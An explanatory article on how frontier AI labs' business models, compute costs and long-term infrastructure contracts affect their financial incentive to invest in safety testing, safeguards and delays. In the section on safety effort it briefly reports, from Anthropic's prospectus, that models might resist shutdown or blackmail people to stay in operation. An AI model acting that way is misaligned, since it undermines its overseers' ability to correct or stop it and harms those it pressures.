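# How the business models of frontier AI labs shape their incentives for safety

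## What the labs sell and what a safety incentive is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They sell access to software that writes text and code, answers questions and increasingly carries out long office tasks by itself. The same software can also do harm. Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that people could misuse its models for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons, and that models acting on their own could produce results nobody intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

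How much a lab spends on preventing such harm depends partly on its leaders' convictions, partly on the law, and partly on how much money a precaution costs the company and how much it brings in. Both amounts depend largely on the lab's business model, meaning what it sells, to whom, and what it has to buy before it can sell anything.

### Training, inference and compute

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a computer turns an input into an output. During training, the lab's computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the parameters a little at a time to bring the output closer to what the lab wants. Training also includes the experiments that lead up to the final run. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that "we grow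 them more than we build them", and that this makes the models hard to control and to make reliable. Safety work is also expensive because a lab has no blueprint to check and has to train the model, or a good part of it, before it can find out what the model does.

Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often shorter than a word. Many customers pay by the token, usually at a price per million.

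Training and inference both use compute, the capacity of specialised chips in data centres. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists its components as fees to cloud providers, rent for data-centre capacity, equipment leases and energy bills. Labs want more compute because it makes their models more capable. Before co-founding Anthropic in 2021, Amodei worked at OpenAI, where he helped discover the "scaling laws". Time's *Inside Anthropic* explains these as the finding that more data and computing power make a better model without the need for new algorithms.

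A lab can put an hour of chip time into its next model, sell it to customers as inference, or use it to check whether a model is safe.

### Where the money comes from

Anthropic and OpenAI have no business other than AI, so investors have to cover any costs that revenue from customers does not.

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. They connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and answers back, and they pay by the token. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that the company expects this revenue to remain "the substantial majority" of its total. In the first half of 2026, 48% of the business came through the cloud marketplaces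 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In these cases, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic.

Anthropic also sells monthly subscriptions to individuals. These are worth more than their fees because people who like Claude on their own account tend to ask for it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the prospectus, where Anthropic described them to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for this reason.

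OpenAI, by contrast, entered the market with a consumer product. Big Technology's mid-2025 profile of Amodei said that OpenAI relied mainly on applications such as ChatGPT, while Anthropic earned most of its revenue through its API. Anthropic's business has since become more mixed. Over half of its customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its own applications in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

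Google, Meta and SpaceX each run an AI lab alongside other businesses. Google and Meta get most of their revenue from advertising, so a new model can make money indirectly by improving a search engine or a social feed. Google also sells computing capacity through its cloud business. SpaceX has rocket and satellite internet businesses, and it now also earns a large income by renting chips to a competitor. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI arm about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Google also invests in Anthropic, supplies it with compute and resells Claude, while offering rival models of its own.

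The type of lab shows whom its managers have to satisfy, but not whether those people want more caution or less. A parent company may be impatient if it needs the new model to defend its main business, or unusually cautious because it has an established name to lose. A rich parent may also make it easier for a lab to be careful, since a late release does not threaten the payroll, but some independent labs may not need that support. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

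### What counts as safety effort

Safety effort here means work or delay that reduces the harm a lab's models might do. Some of it is testing, in which staff or outside experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Testing misses things, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that some abilities may be discovered only after deployment, when the company might have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense.

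Safeguards against misuse operate once the model is in service. A lab can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the traffic, and reserve riskier abilities for customers it has vetted. Alignment research instead tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. The failures Anthropic describes to investors include models that resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

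Labs also have to guard the model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's filters. Anthropic says hostile states might try to steal them, as might insiders, including people who take a job there under a false identity.

A lab can also delay training or releasing a model until the other work has caught up. Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Delay produces nothing by itself, but the rest of the list may depend on it. Anthropic acknowledges that new models could follow one another too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

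These precautions cost the labs money in different ways. Testing requires spending on chips and salaries. Filters turn away some honest customers along with the dishonest ones. A delay reduces sales for as long as it lasts, and perhaps for longer if customers switch to a competitor and stay there.

### The safety incentive and the externality gap

Suppose one could measure a lab's safety effort on a single scale, s, such as hours of expert testing. Let b(s) be the private marginal benefit: what one more unit of effort earns or saves the lab, through customers won and through accidents and lawsuits avoided. Let c(s) be the private marginal cost of that unit. The safety incentive is the difference:

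safety incentive = b(s) − c(s)

While the difference is positive, another hour of testing pays for itself, and a profit-seeking lab adds it. The first hours catch the most glaring flaws and later ones find less, so b(s) falls as effort rises, while c(s) stays level or climbs. The lab stops at the level s₁, where

b(s₁) = c(s₁).

Other people benefit from the testing too. Call their marginal benefit e(s). Society as a whole would continue to a level s₂, where

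b(s₂) + e(s₂) = c(s₂).

As long as e(s) is positive, s₂ is greater than s₁. Economists call e(s) an externality, a benefit or harm to people outside the transaction that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. The extra effort from s₁ to s₂ would be worth what it costs to society as a whole, but the lab has no financial reason to make it.

A haulage firm has the same problem with its brakes. Say that inspecting a lorry costs $400 (the figures are invented). The third inspection of the year saves the firm $400 in expected damage to lorry and cargo, the fourth $250, the fifth $150 and the sixth $100, so the firm stops at three. But a lorry with bad brakes also hits other people. Suppose each inspection saves them twice as much as it saves the firm. The fourth is then worth $750 in total, the fifth $450 and the sixth $300, so the lorry should get five inspections rather than three. The firm's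 customers do not close this gap, because they will pay something for sound brakes to get their cargo delivered, but they will not pay extra to protect pedestrians.

On the road, courts and insurers correct much of this problem. If the firm has to compensate the pedestrian, part of e(s) moves into b(s), and an insurer that charges more for badly maintained lorries makes the firm pay for the risk before an accident happens. This works less well for frontier AI. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. A company also cannot lose more than everything it owns, so damage beyond that point doesn't enter its calculation, whatever a court might award.

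The formula uses the lab's costs, which are not always society's costs. When a lab delays a model and a customer goes to a rival, the lab loses a sale but the rival gains one, so the lab has a stronger reason to hurry than society does. But a delay also keeps the product from people who would have gained more from it than they paid, and the lab does not count that loss. There is also no good estimate of how much another month of testing lowers the chance of a catastrophe. The formula is more useful for judging whether a feature of the business strengthens or weakens the incentive for safety than for measuring by how much.

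A lab can also do more than its incentive supports, because the people who run it may care about the pedestrian. Anthropic has made a similar concern part of its directors' legal duties. It is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the terms used above, directors must give e(s) some weight, but the duty doesn't specify how much.

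### Two claims about commercial pressure

Many people expect commercial pressure to weaken safety. While still at OpenAI, Amodei grew concerned that scaling combined with market incentives could undermine safety, according to Time. He now faces that pressure at Anthropic. "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, adding that Anthropic's safety work makes things harder still (Fortune, 2026). In the formula, the pressure works mainly by raising c(s), because a week of waiting or a refused request costs more when rivals are ready to take the customer.

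The opposing claim is that customers pay for safety, and Amodei makes this one too. A Fortune profile from December 2025 has a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes him as telling the magazine that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, and that building such models is also how to avoid disaster. He contrasts this with the parts of the industry that pursue engagement and advertising, and, according to TechRadar, he presents selling to enterprises as a way to stay useful without giving up one's values. If he is right, demand raises b(s). A bank that gives software access to its customers' records has good reason to pay more for a model that follows instructions.

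The same man is the main source for both claims, and he has a stake in each. He says that his company makes sacrifices for safety, and he tells investors that those sacrifices are profitable. So far the evidence is only testimony. Still, both claims can be true, because buyers care about some harms far more than others. Customers will pay to keep a model from deleting their files or leaking their data, because they suffer the harm themselves. If a stranger uses the model to help design a weapon, most of the victims are people who never bought anything from the company, and an ordinary customer may notice the safeguard only when it blocks a harmless request. Even for these harms b(s) is not zero, since a public disaster would frighten buyers away.

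Shareholders may view safety differently from customers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. This is one critic's reading, and lawyers' caution could explain some of the tone. But if it is correct, Anthropic advertises its caution to customers while saying less to shareholders about what that caution requires it to give up.

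## What it costs to train and serve a model

How much a precaution costs a lab depends on which of the lab's expenses grow with its sales and which it has to pay regardless. Both kinds appear in the income statement, which sets a company's revenue against its costs for a year or a quarter.

### Costs before and after the first sale

A lab spends its research and development budget before the new model has earned anything. The money pays for researchers and for chip time to run experiments and training. This cost stays the same whether the finished model answers a thousand requests or a trillion.

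Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI in 2025 both spent more on research and development than on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and the staff's own use of Claude took at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill, or 66%. Running Claude for paying customers took $2.38 billion, and free users at most $640 million. Zitron's (2026) newsletter article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for serving customers, based on audited accounts that the Financial Times independently verified. These figures do not separate the final training run from the experiments and failed attempts before it, so they don't show the cost of developing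 any one model.

Inference makes up most of the direct cost of serving customers, which accountants call cost of revenue. Every request adds to this cost in principle, but Anthropic usually books its chips 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, and the company told investors that its compute base "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". It runs the chips as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them between research and customers. When the pool has spare capacity, an extra request costs Anthropic very little new cash, though it uses chip time that a researcher could have had. When the pool is full, Anthropic has to rent more capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price.

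Safety testing uses the same chips as research and customer service, so it can cost more than the amount recorded in the accounts. Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says that demand consistently exceeded its capacity. If a test that used $1 million of chip time displaced paying customers, it could cost up to $7 million in sales. Anthropic can avoid losing those sales by taking the chips from research or renting replacements, so the real cost is probably well below that maximum. A lab with idle chips could run the same test at almost no extra cost.

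Anthropic records the cut that Amazon, Google and Microsoft take when they resell Claude under sales and marketing instead of cost of revenue. Unlike advertising spending, which a lab can choose, this cut grows with every sale. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing.

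Salaries have no separate line, because each line includes the pay of the people who work on it. Much of that pay is in shares. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts Anthropic's stock-based pay at $2.2 billion for the half-year. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's at $6 billion for 2025. Safety has no separate line either. Testing before release presumably falls under research and development, and running filters under cost of revenue.

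### OpenAI and Anthropic side by side

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion. It spent $19.18 billion on research and development, almost one and a half times its revenue. Cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, sales and marketing $5.73 billion, and administration $1.57 billion. Its operating loss, which excludes interest and other financial items, was $20.92 billion.

Anthropic had about a third of OpenAI's revenue that year and lost money at a similar rate. Daily Sabah gives its 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion and its operating loss as $8.06 billion, so it spent $2.76 for every dollar it earned, compared with $2.60 for OpenAI. According to a Wall Street Journal figure that thezvi quotes, Anthropic's compute bill was $7.3 billion, more than one and a half times its revenue.

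In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute spending had nearly quadrupled, so compute fell from 201% of revenue to 55%. The table gives each company's spending for every $100 of revenue. Anthropic's research figure is derived from a calculation by OnlyCFO, and its administration figure is what remains after subtracting the other lines.

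| Per $100 of revenue | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $57 | $15 |
| Research and development | $147 | about $60 |
| Sales and marketing | $44 | about $19 |
| Administration and other costs | $12 | about $10 |
| Operating loss | $160 | $4 |

The comparison favours Anthropic because the figures cover different periods, and Anthropic's revenue grew enormously between them. OpenAI has filed its own prospectus only confidentially, so outsiders cannot check whether its 2026 accounts show the same improvement.

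Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Anthropic's rose from 12% to 85% in a year, above the 70–80% that Sevilla and colleagues give as typical for software. But a software company can sell the same program for years, whereas models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Some of its research spending is therefore a cost of keeping existing customers. If an arbitrary half of the research budget is moved into cost of revenue, as OnlyCFO does, the margin falls to 55.5%. Moving all of it would leave about 26%.

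### A profit in one quarter and a loss in the next

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but had none in the third. The table's first-quarter revenue comes from investor documents that Bloomberg saw and Fortune (2026) reported. Later revenue figures are from Financial Express. The other first-quarter entries and the second-quarter compute figure are calculated from published totals.

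| 2026 | Revenue | Compute | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73bn | about $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.67bn | $14.4bn |
| Second quarter | $11.56bn | about $5.6bn | 48% | +$0.97bn | $66.3bn |
| Third quarter | $16.96bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.57bn | $23.3bn |

In the second quarter, revenue more than doubled while compute costs rose by about two thirds. When most costs are fixed, profit rises and falls much more than revenue does, an effect called operating leverage.

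Anthropic fell into a loss in the third quarter even though its revenue grew by another $5.4 billion. It mainly blamed $5 billion of compute bought through short-term deals, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive compute still hurt profitability, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, a measure the company defines itself, fell from 19% to 15%. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects at most one or two more profitable quarters before the losses return.

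### Why Anthropic's net losses are so large

Anthropic had its largest quarterly net loss of the year, $66.3 billion, in the same quarter as its first operating profit. Net loss includes financial items as well as the cost of running the business, and one of Anthropic's financial items is far larger than everything else in the total.

Amazon, Google and other backers lent Anthropic billions through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares, as Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, explain. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that will convert into 1% of its shares, at a time when the whole company is worth $100 billion. A year later the company is worth $300 billion, and the note $3 billion. The accounts treat the note as a debt, so the company reports a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid nobody anything.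 (These figures are invented and leave out interest.)

The charge has grown with Anthropic's valuation. Hindustan Times lists $1 billion for 2023, $5.4 billion for 2024 and $34.3 billion for 2025. Together with similar instruments, the notes accounted for $94.3 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026. The other shareholders bear a real cost, because the noteholders will own part of a company that has become far more valuable. But at the end of June 2026, Anthropic's cash was only $9.4 billion less than the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding.

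OpenAI's 2025 accounts contain a similar charge of $41.55 billion, which also made its net loss much larger than its operating loss. Such losses give managers little reason to rush a release, since the company doesn't have to pay them in cash. The operating result is therefore a better guide to financial pressure than the net result.

### Conflicting figures for OpenAI

OpenAI's audited revenue and cost of revenue for 2025 imply a gross margin of about 43%. Earlier press reports put it at 33%. *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, a blog post by Dubach, describes the 33% figure as an "adjusted" margin, down from 40% in 2024 as inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion.

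Those inference costs exceed the audited cost of revenue, $7.5 billion, so some inference must appear on another line of the accounts. The most likely explanation is free use of ChatGPT. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that only about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025 served paying users. They suspect that the company counts the cost of free use as marketing, and OpenAI's sales and marketing costs did rise from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion in a year.

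Free users cannot explain the whole gap, because it ran the other way in 2024, when the audited figures give a margin of 28%, well below the reported 40%. The audited costs must have included something else, perhaps the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly passes to Microsoft. For 2025 that share would be $2.6 billion, and adding it to the $4.5 billion cost of serving paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the audited figure. This is still guesswork, and it is weakened by the fact that Microsoft charged OpenAI only $527 million under sales and marketing, so most of the free use would have had to run on other companies' chips. If the guess is right, the reported 33% margin is what OpenAI kept after running its models for everybody, and the audited 43% is what it kept after serving paying customers and paying Microsoft its share.

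OpenAI's more recent revenue is even less certain. Press reports from autumn 2026 put its run rate at either $50 billion or nearly $70 billion. A run rate scales revenue from a short recent period, chosen by the company, up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its current monthly subscription fees. At a company growing 12% a month, a run rate of $50 billion becomes $70 billion in three months, so both reports could be correct if they describe different dates. They may also differ on whether to count money that goes to partners. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy while OpenAI's accounts are confidential. Anthropic's figures show how wide such gaps can be. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, but it had booked only about $35 billion over the previous twelve months.

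### One model as an investment

Amodei argues that a lab can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example, as Dubach reports it, a lab trains a model for $100 million and takes in $200 million from it. If the lab spends $1 billion training the next model while the first is on sale, it loses $800 million that year. The second model then brings in $2 billion, but the lab is now spending $10 billion on the third, so it loses $8 billion. The losses end when training costs stop rising and the lab can earn money from its latest model without paying for a bigger one.

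The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. A model that brings in twice its training cost breaks even only if the gross margin is at least 50%. At OpenAI's 43%, the $200 million in revenue would leave $86 million, which is less than the training cost. At the 85% Anthropic reached in early 2026, it would leave $170 million.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model from August to December 2025. They had no accounts for GPT-5 alone, so they used figures for all of OpenAI's products over those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. For development, they counted only what OpenAI spent on research in the four months between the releases of o3, an earlier model, and GPT-5. That was about $5 billion, so GPT-5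 had not recovered its development cost when OpenAI replaced it.

Call the development cost D, the monthly gross profit g and the number of months on sale T. The model repays its cost after D/g months, and over its whole life it earns

surplus = g × T − D.

For GPT-5, D was $5 billion and g about $0.5 billion, so payback would have taken ten months. The table shows how the result depends on the model's lifespan, assuming constant monthly gross profit.

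| Months on sale | Gross profit | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10bn | +$5bn |
| 12 | $6bn | +$1bn |
| 10 | $5bn | 0 |
| 6 | $3bn | −$2bn |
| 4 | $2bn | −$3bn |

Zitron published OpenAI's audited accounts after this analysis. They show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research in 2025, where Sevilla and colleagues had assumed $15 billion, and that its margin was 43% rather than about 30%. Scaling the estimates to match raises the development cost to $6.4 billion and the gross profit to $2.6 billion, so payback still takes about ten months.

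The calculation is also rough because it attributes to GPT-5 both revenue from older models that were still on sale and the cost of research that will also help its successors. Sevilla and colleagues add that even an unprofitable model may be a good investment if it attracts customers and helps the lab raise money for the next one. Epoch AI discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

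Anthropic's 2026 accounts support Amodei's claim much better than GPT-5 does. Its gross profit in the first half of the year was $13.9 billion, more than the $12.65 billion it spent in all of 2025. After partner fees and marketing, it still had more left than the roughly $9.7 billion it spent on research in the same six months. Customers seem to have repaid the development of the models they were using and most of the next generation's. But this happened during a burst of growth that may not last. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to Claude models that compared poorly with OpenAI's, while Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation.

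A model's short life also makes caution more expensive. Suppose a lab with GPT-5's figures delays its model for one more month of testing, and a rival's release will make the model obsolete on the same date regardless. The delay costs the lab up to $500 million in gross profit, which is a tenth of the model's surplus if it would otherwise have sold for 20 months and half if it would have sold for 12.

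In principle, the development cost should not affect the decision, because the lab has already spent that money and the delay costs the same whether or not the model ever earns it back. In practice, the development cost matters when the lab needs the surplus to train its next model or needs to show investors that its models earn back what they cost. The loss will be smaller than $500 million if customers keep using the lab's previous model while they wait. If launching late doesn't shorten the time the model stays competitive, the lab still gets most of the money, a month later.

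## Paying for data centres years ahead

A lab that holds back a model loses sales but still has to pay for the chips that would have run it. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045. It warned investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its products, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth is slower than expected, the company could run short of cash and default on its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

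### Why labs reserve compute before they know the demand

A new data centre needs a site, permits, a power connection and many scarce chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that permits, lawsuits and equipment shortages could delay new capacity. A lab that waits for customers before ordering capacity may have nothing to sell them for a year. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), Anthropic says it is ordering so much so early because it expects future demand to be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

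Ordering too little compute is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026, when $5 billion of short-term compute helped push it into a loss. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to buy more short-term compute in the near term.

A lab can weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let r be the price of reserving one unit of compute, v what that unit is worth to the lab if it turns out to need it, and q the probability that it will. Reserving the unit pays when

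q × v > r.

If a lab could always buy a unit of compute later at 1.5 times the reserved price (an invented ratio), reserving it would be worthwhile only if the chance of needing it were more than two-thirds. But sometimes no compute is available later, and the lab loses the sale. In that case, at Anthropic's ratio of almost $7 of revenue to each dollar of serving costs, reserving is worthwhile once the chance of needing the unit exceeds about 15%. The real threshold is higher, because resellers take part of the revenue and the last unit reserved would probably do less valuable work than the average one. Still, a lab with margins like these has good reason to reserve compute that it may well not need, and it can end up with idle chips even if it planned well.

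Customers may also adopt AI more slowly than companies build data centres for it. The Observer column *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) predicts that the demand will come eventually, but reports that many large companies still run only basic applications and a handful of AI agents.

### Take-or-pay contracts, leases and chip-backed debt

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract. Its agreement with Google has similar terms.

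Anthropic also leases equipment. Its largest leases, with the chipmaker Broadcom, are for TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips) and total $161.2 billion in rent. Each lease lasts five years, and neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion in loans to supply Anthropic with chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). A newly created company borrows the money, buys chips and networking gear from Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. About $43.5 billion is senior debt, which the new company must repay first, so the remaining lenders take more risk.

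If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders are left with used chips, so Broadcom has guaranteed them part of what they are owed. If the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will pay the difference, as UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to $43 billion under this guarantee.

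Broadcom had already promised up to $29 billion in support of an earlier deal. That deal, backed by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, financed $35 billion of equipment, enough for one gigawatt of computing capacity, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up* (2026). The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom financially strong but warns that several such deals in quick succession would increase the risk.

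### Anthropic's contracts and the published totals

The table follows Tom's Hardware's list of the deals that Anthropic named in its first public prospectus, but uses a later figure from Hindustan Times for Google's cloud contract.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161bn | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | only on default |
| Google, cloud services | about $121bn | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
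| SpaceX | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9bn | to May 2033 | a breach, or capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Nscale, a smaller cloud company | up to $44.6bn | into 2033 | a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda, a smaller cloud company | about $41.3bn | into 2034 | $34.9bn lapses if Lambda cannot secure a site in time and either side ends it |
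| AMD, a chipmaker | over $20bn expected | first capacity in 2027 | no fixed sum; can cancel if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and others, more TPUs | $125–150bn planned | delivery 2028–2031 | payment depends on delivery and other conditions |

Journalists have published very different totals for these commitments, mainly because they worked from successive versions of the prospectus and counted different contracts.

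| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $417bn | binding agreements with compute providers | contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned |
| $518bn | six suppliers, at the amounts in a confidential draft | Nscale, Lambda and the planned TPUs |
| $542–567bn | the $417bn plus the planned TPUs | contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| $782–807bn | every deal in the table above, with Google at its earlier $114.5bn | deals that Anthropic did not describe |
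| $895.4bn | all purchase commitments and leases, early November | the planned TPUs and AMD |
| $900.9bn | purchase commitments and leases, 10 November | presumably the same |

The $518 billion can be rebuilt from the amounts in CNA's report, which Reuters wrote after seeing the draft. In billions of dollars, with Broadcom first and then Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and AMD:

161.2 + 111.1 + 110 + 31.4 + 84.5 + 20 = 518.2

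The first four make up 80% of the sum, matching the share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The draft was out of date within weeks because Anthropic enlarged its contracts with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

UA.News, relaying a Fortune report, dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. This is hard to believe, since Anthropic's purchase minimums were then about $55 billion and it did not finalise the Amazon contract until April 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says Anthropic has made these commitments "since late 2025", which fits those facts better.

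MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware both put the upper figure at $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating that figure as a fixed liability, because it combines firm obligations with spending that may never happen.

Both November figures are Anthropic's own. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives the higher one. Without AMD and the planned TPUs, the named contracts in the first table total about $644 billion, which leaves some $250 billion unexplained. Long data centre leases probably account for much of it, since none of the named contracts with an end date runs past 2036 and Anthropic expects to be paying until 2045. The company has begun to lease capacity at sites where partners provide the land and power, partly to depend less on cloud companies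 that compete with it. If Anthropic also went ahead with AMD and the planned TPUs, the total would pass $1 trillion.

OpenAI's figures describe a plan, so they are not directly comparable. By November 2025 the company had announced more than $1 trillion in infrastructure obligations, according to WTOP's *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). In February 2026 it gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). She points out that the February figure covered only compute, while the July figure covered compute and infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. OpenAI still expected to use up $278 billion in cash, less than the $305 billion it had forecast in May, because partners finance much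 of the building. The plan assumes that revenue will grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or 77% a year.

### How much Anthropic has to sell

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its compute commitments in the year to 30 September 2027. Revenue at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year, would not quite cover that.

To keep compute at 55% of revenue, as in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would need sales of

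$70 billion ÷ 0.55 = about $127 billion.

It would reach that total if revenue grew by about 27% every quarter. That rate is very fast for a company of its size, though well below the third quarter's 47%.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic records every payment as an expense in the year it falls due and buys no other compute. In practice, Anthropic may record some payments as expenses over later years, and it will almost certainly buy more capacity at short notice.

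The next table shows how much profit would change with revenue if compute costs stayed at $70 billion and all other costs were a third of revenue. That was roughly their share in the third quarter, excluding the one-off charge for matching donations.

| Sales in the year | Compute as share of sales | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| $68bn | 103% | −$25bn |
| $105bn | 67% | 0 |
| $114bn | 61% | +$6bn |
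| $127bn | 55% | +$15bn |
| $160bn | 44% | +$37bn |

If Anthropic's sales were 10% lower, at $114 billion instead of $127 billion, its profit would fall by more than half. If sales were $160 billion, 26% above the $127 billion figure, profit would more than double. If Anthropic could cut its compute bill in proportion to sales, a 10% shortfall in sales would reduce profit by only 10%.

The bills get larger after the first year. Of the $895.4 billion total, Anthropic expects to incur about $447.5 billion before December 2030. If about $70 billion of that falls in the first year, the rest averages about $116 billion a year. Keeping compute at 55% of sales would then require annual sales of about $211 billion, slightly more than the $190–200 billion Anthropic reportedly forecasts for 2028. In effect, Anthropic can comfortably afford the contracts it has signed only if its sales roughly match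 its forecast.

### How fixed bills could weaken safety

Suppose a new safeguard would cost Anthropic $100 million in sales. If Anthropic paid for chips only when it used them, it would save about $15 million by not serving those customers, based on its margin in early 2026, and lose $85 million. If it has already paid for the chips, it saves nothing and loses the full $100 million. The difference is larger for a lab with a thinner margin. At OpenAI's 2025 margin, the loss would rise from $43 million to $100 million. Fixed bills therefore raise c(s), the cost side of the safety incentive.

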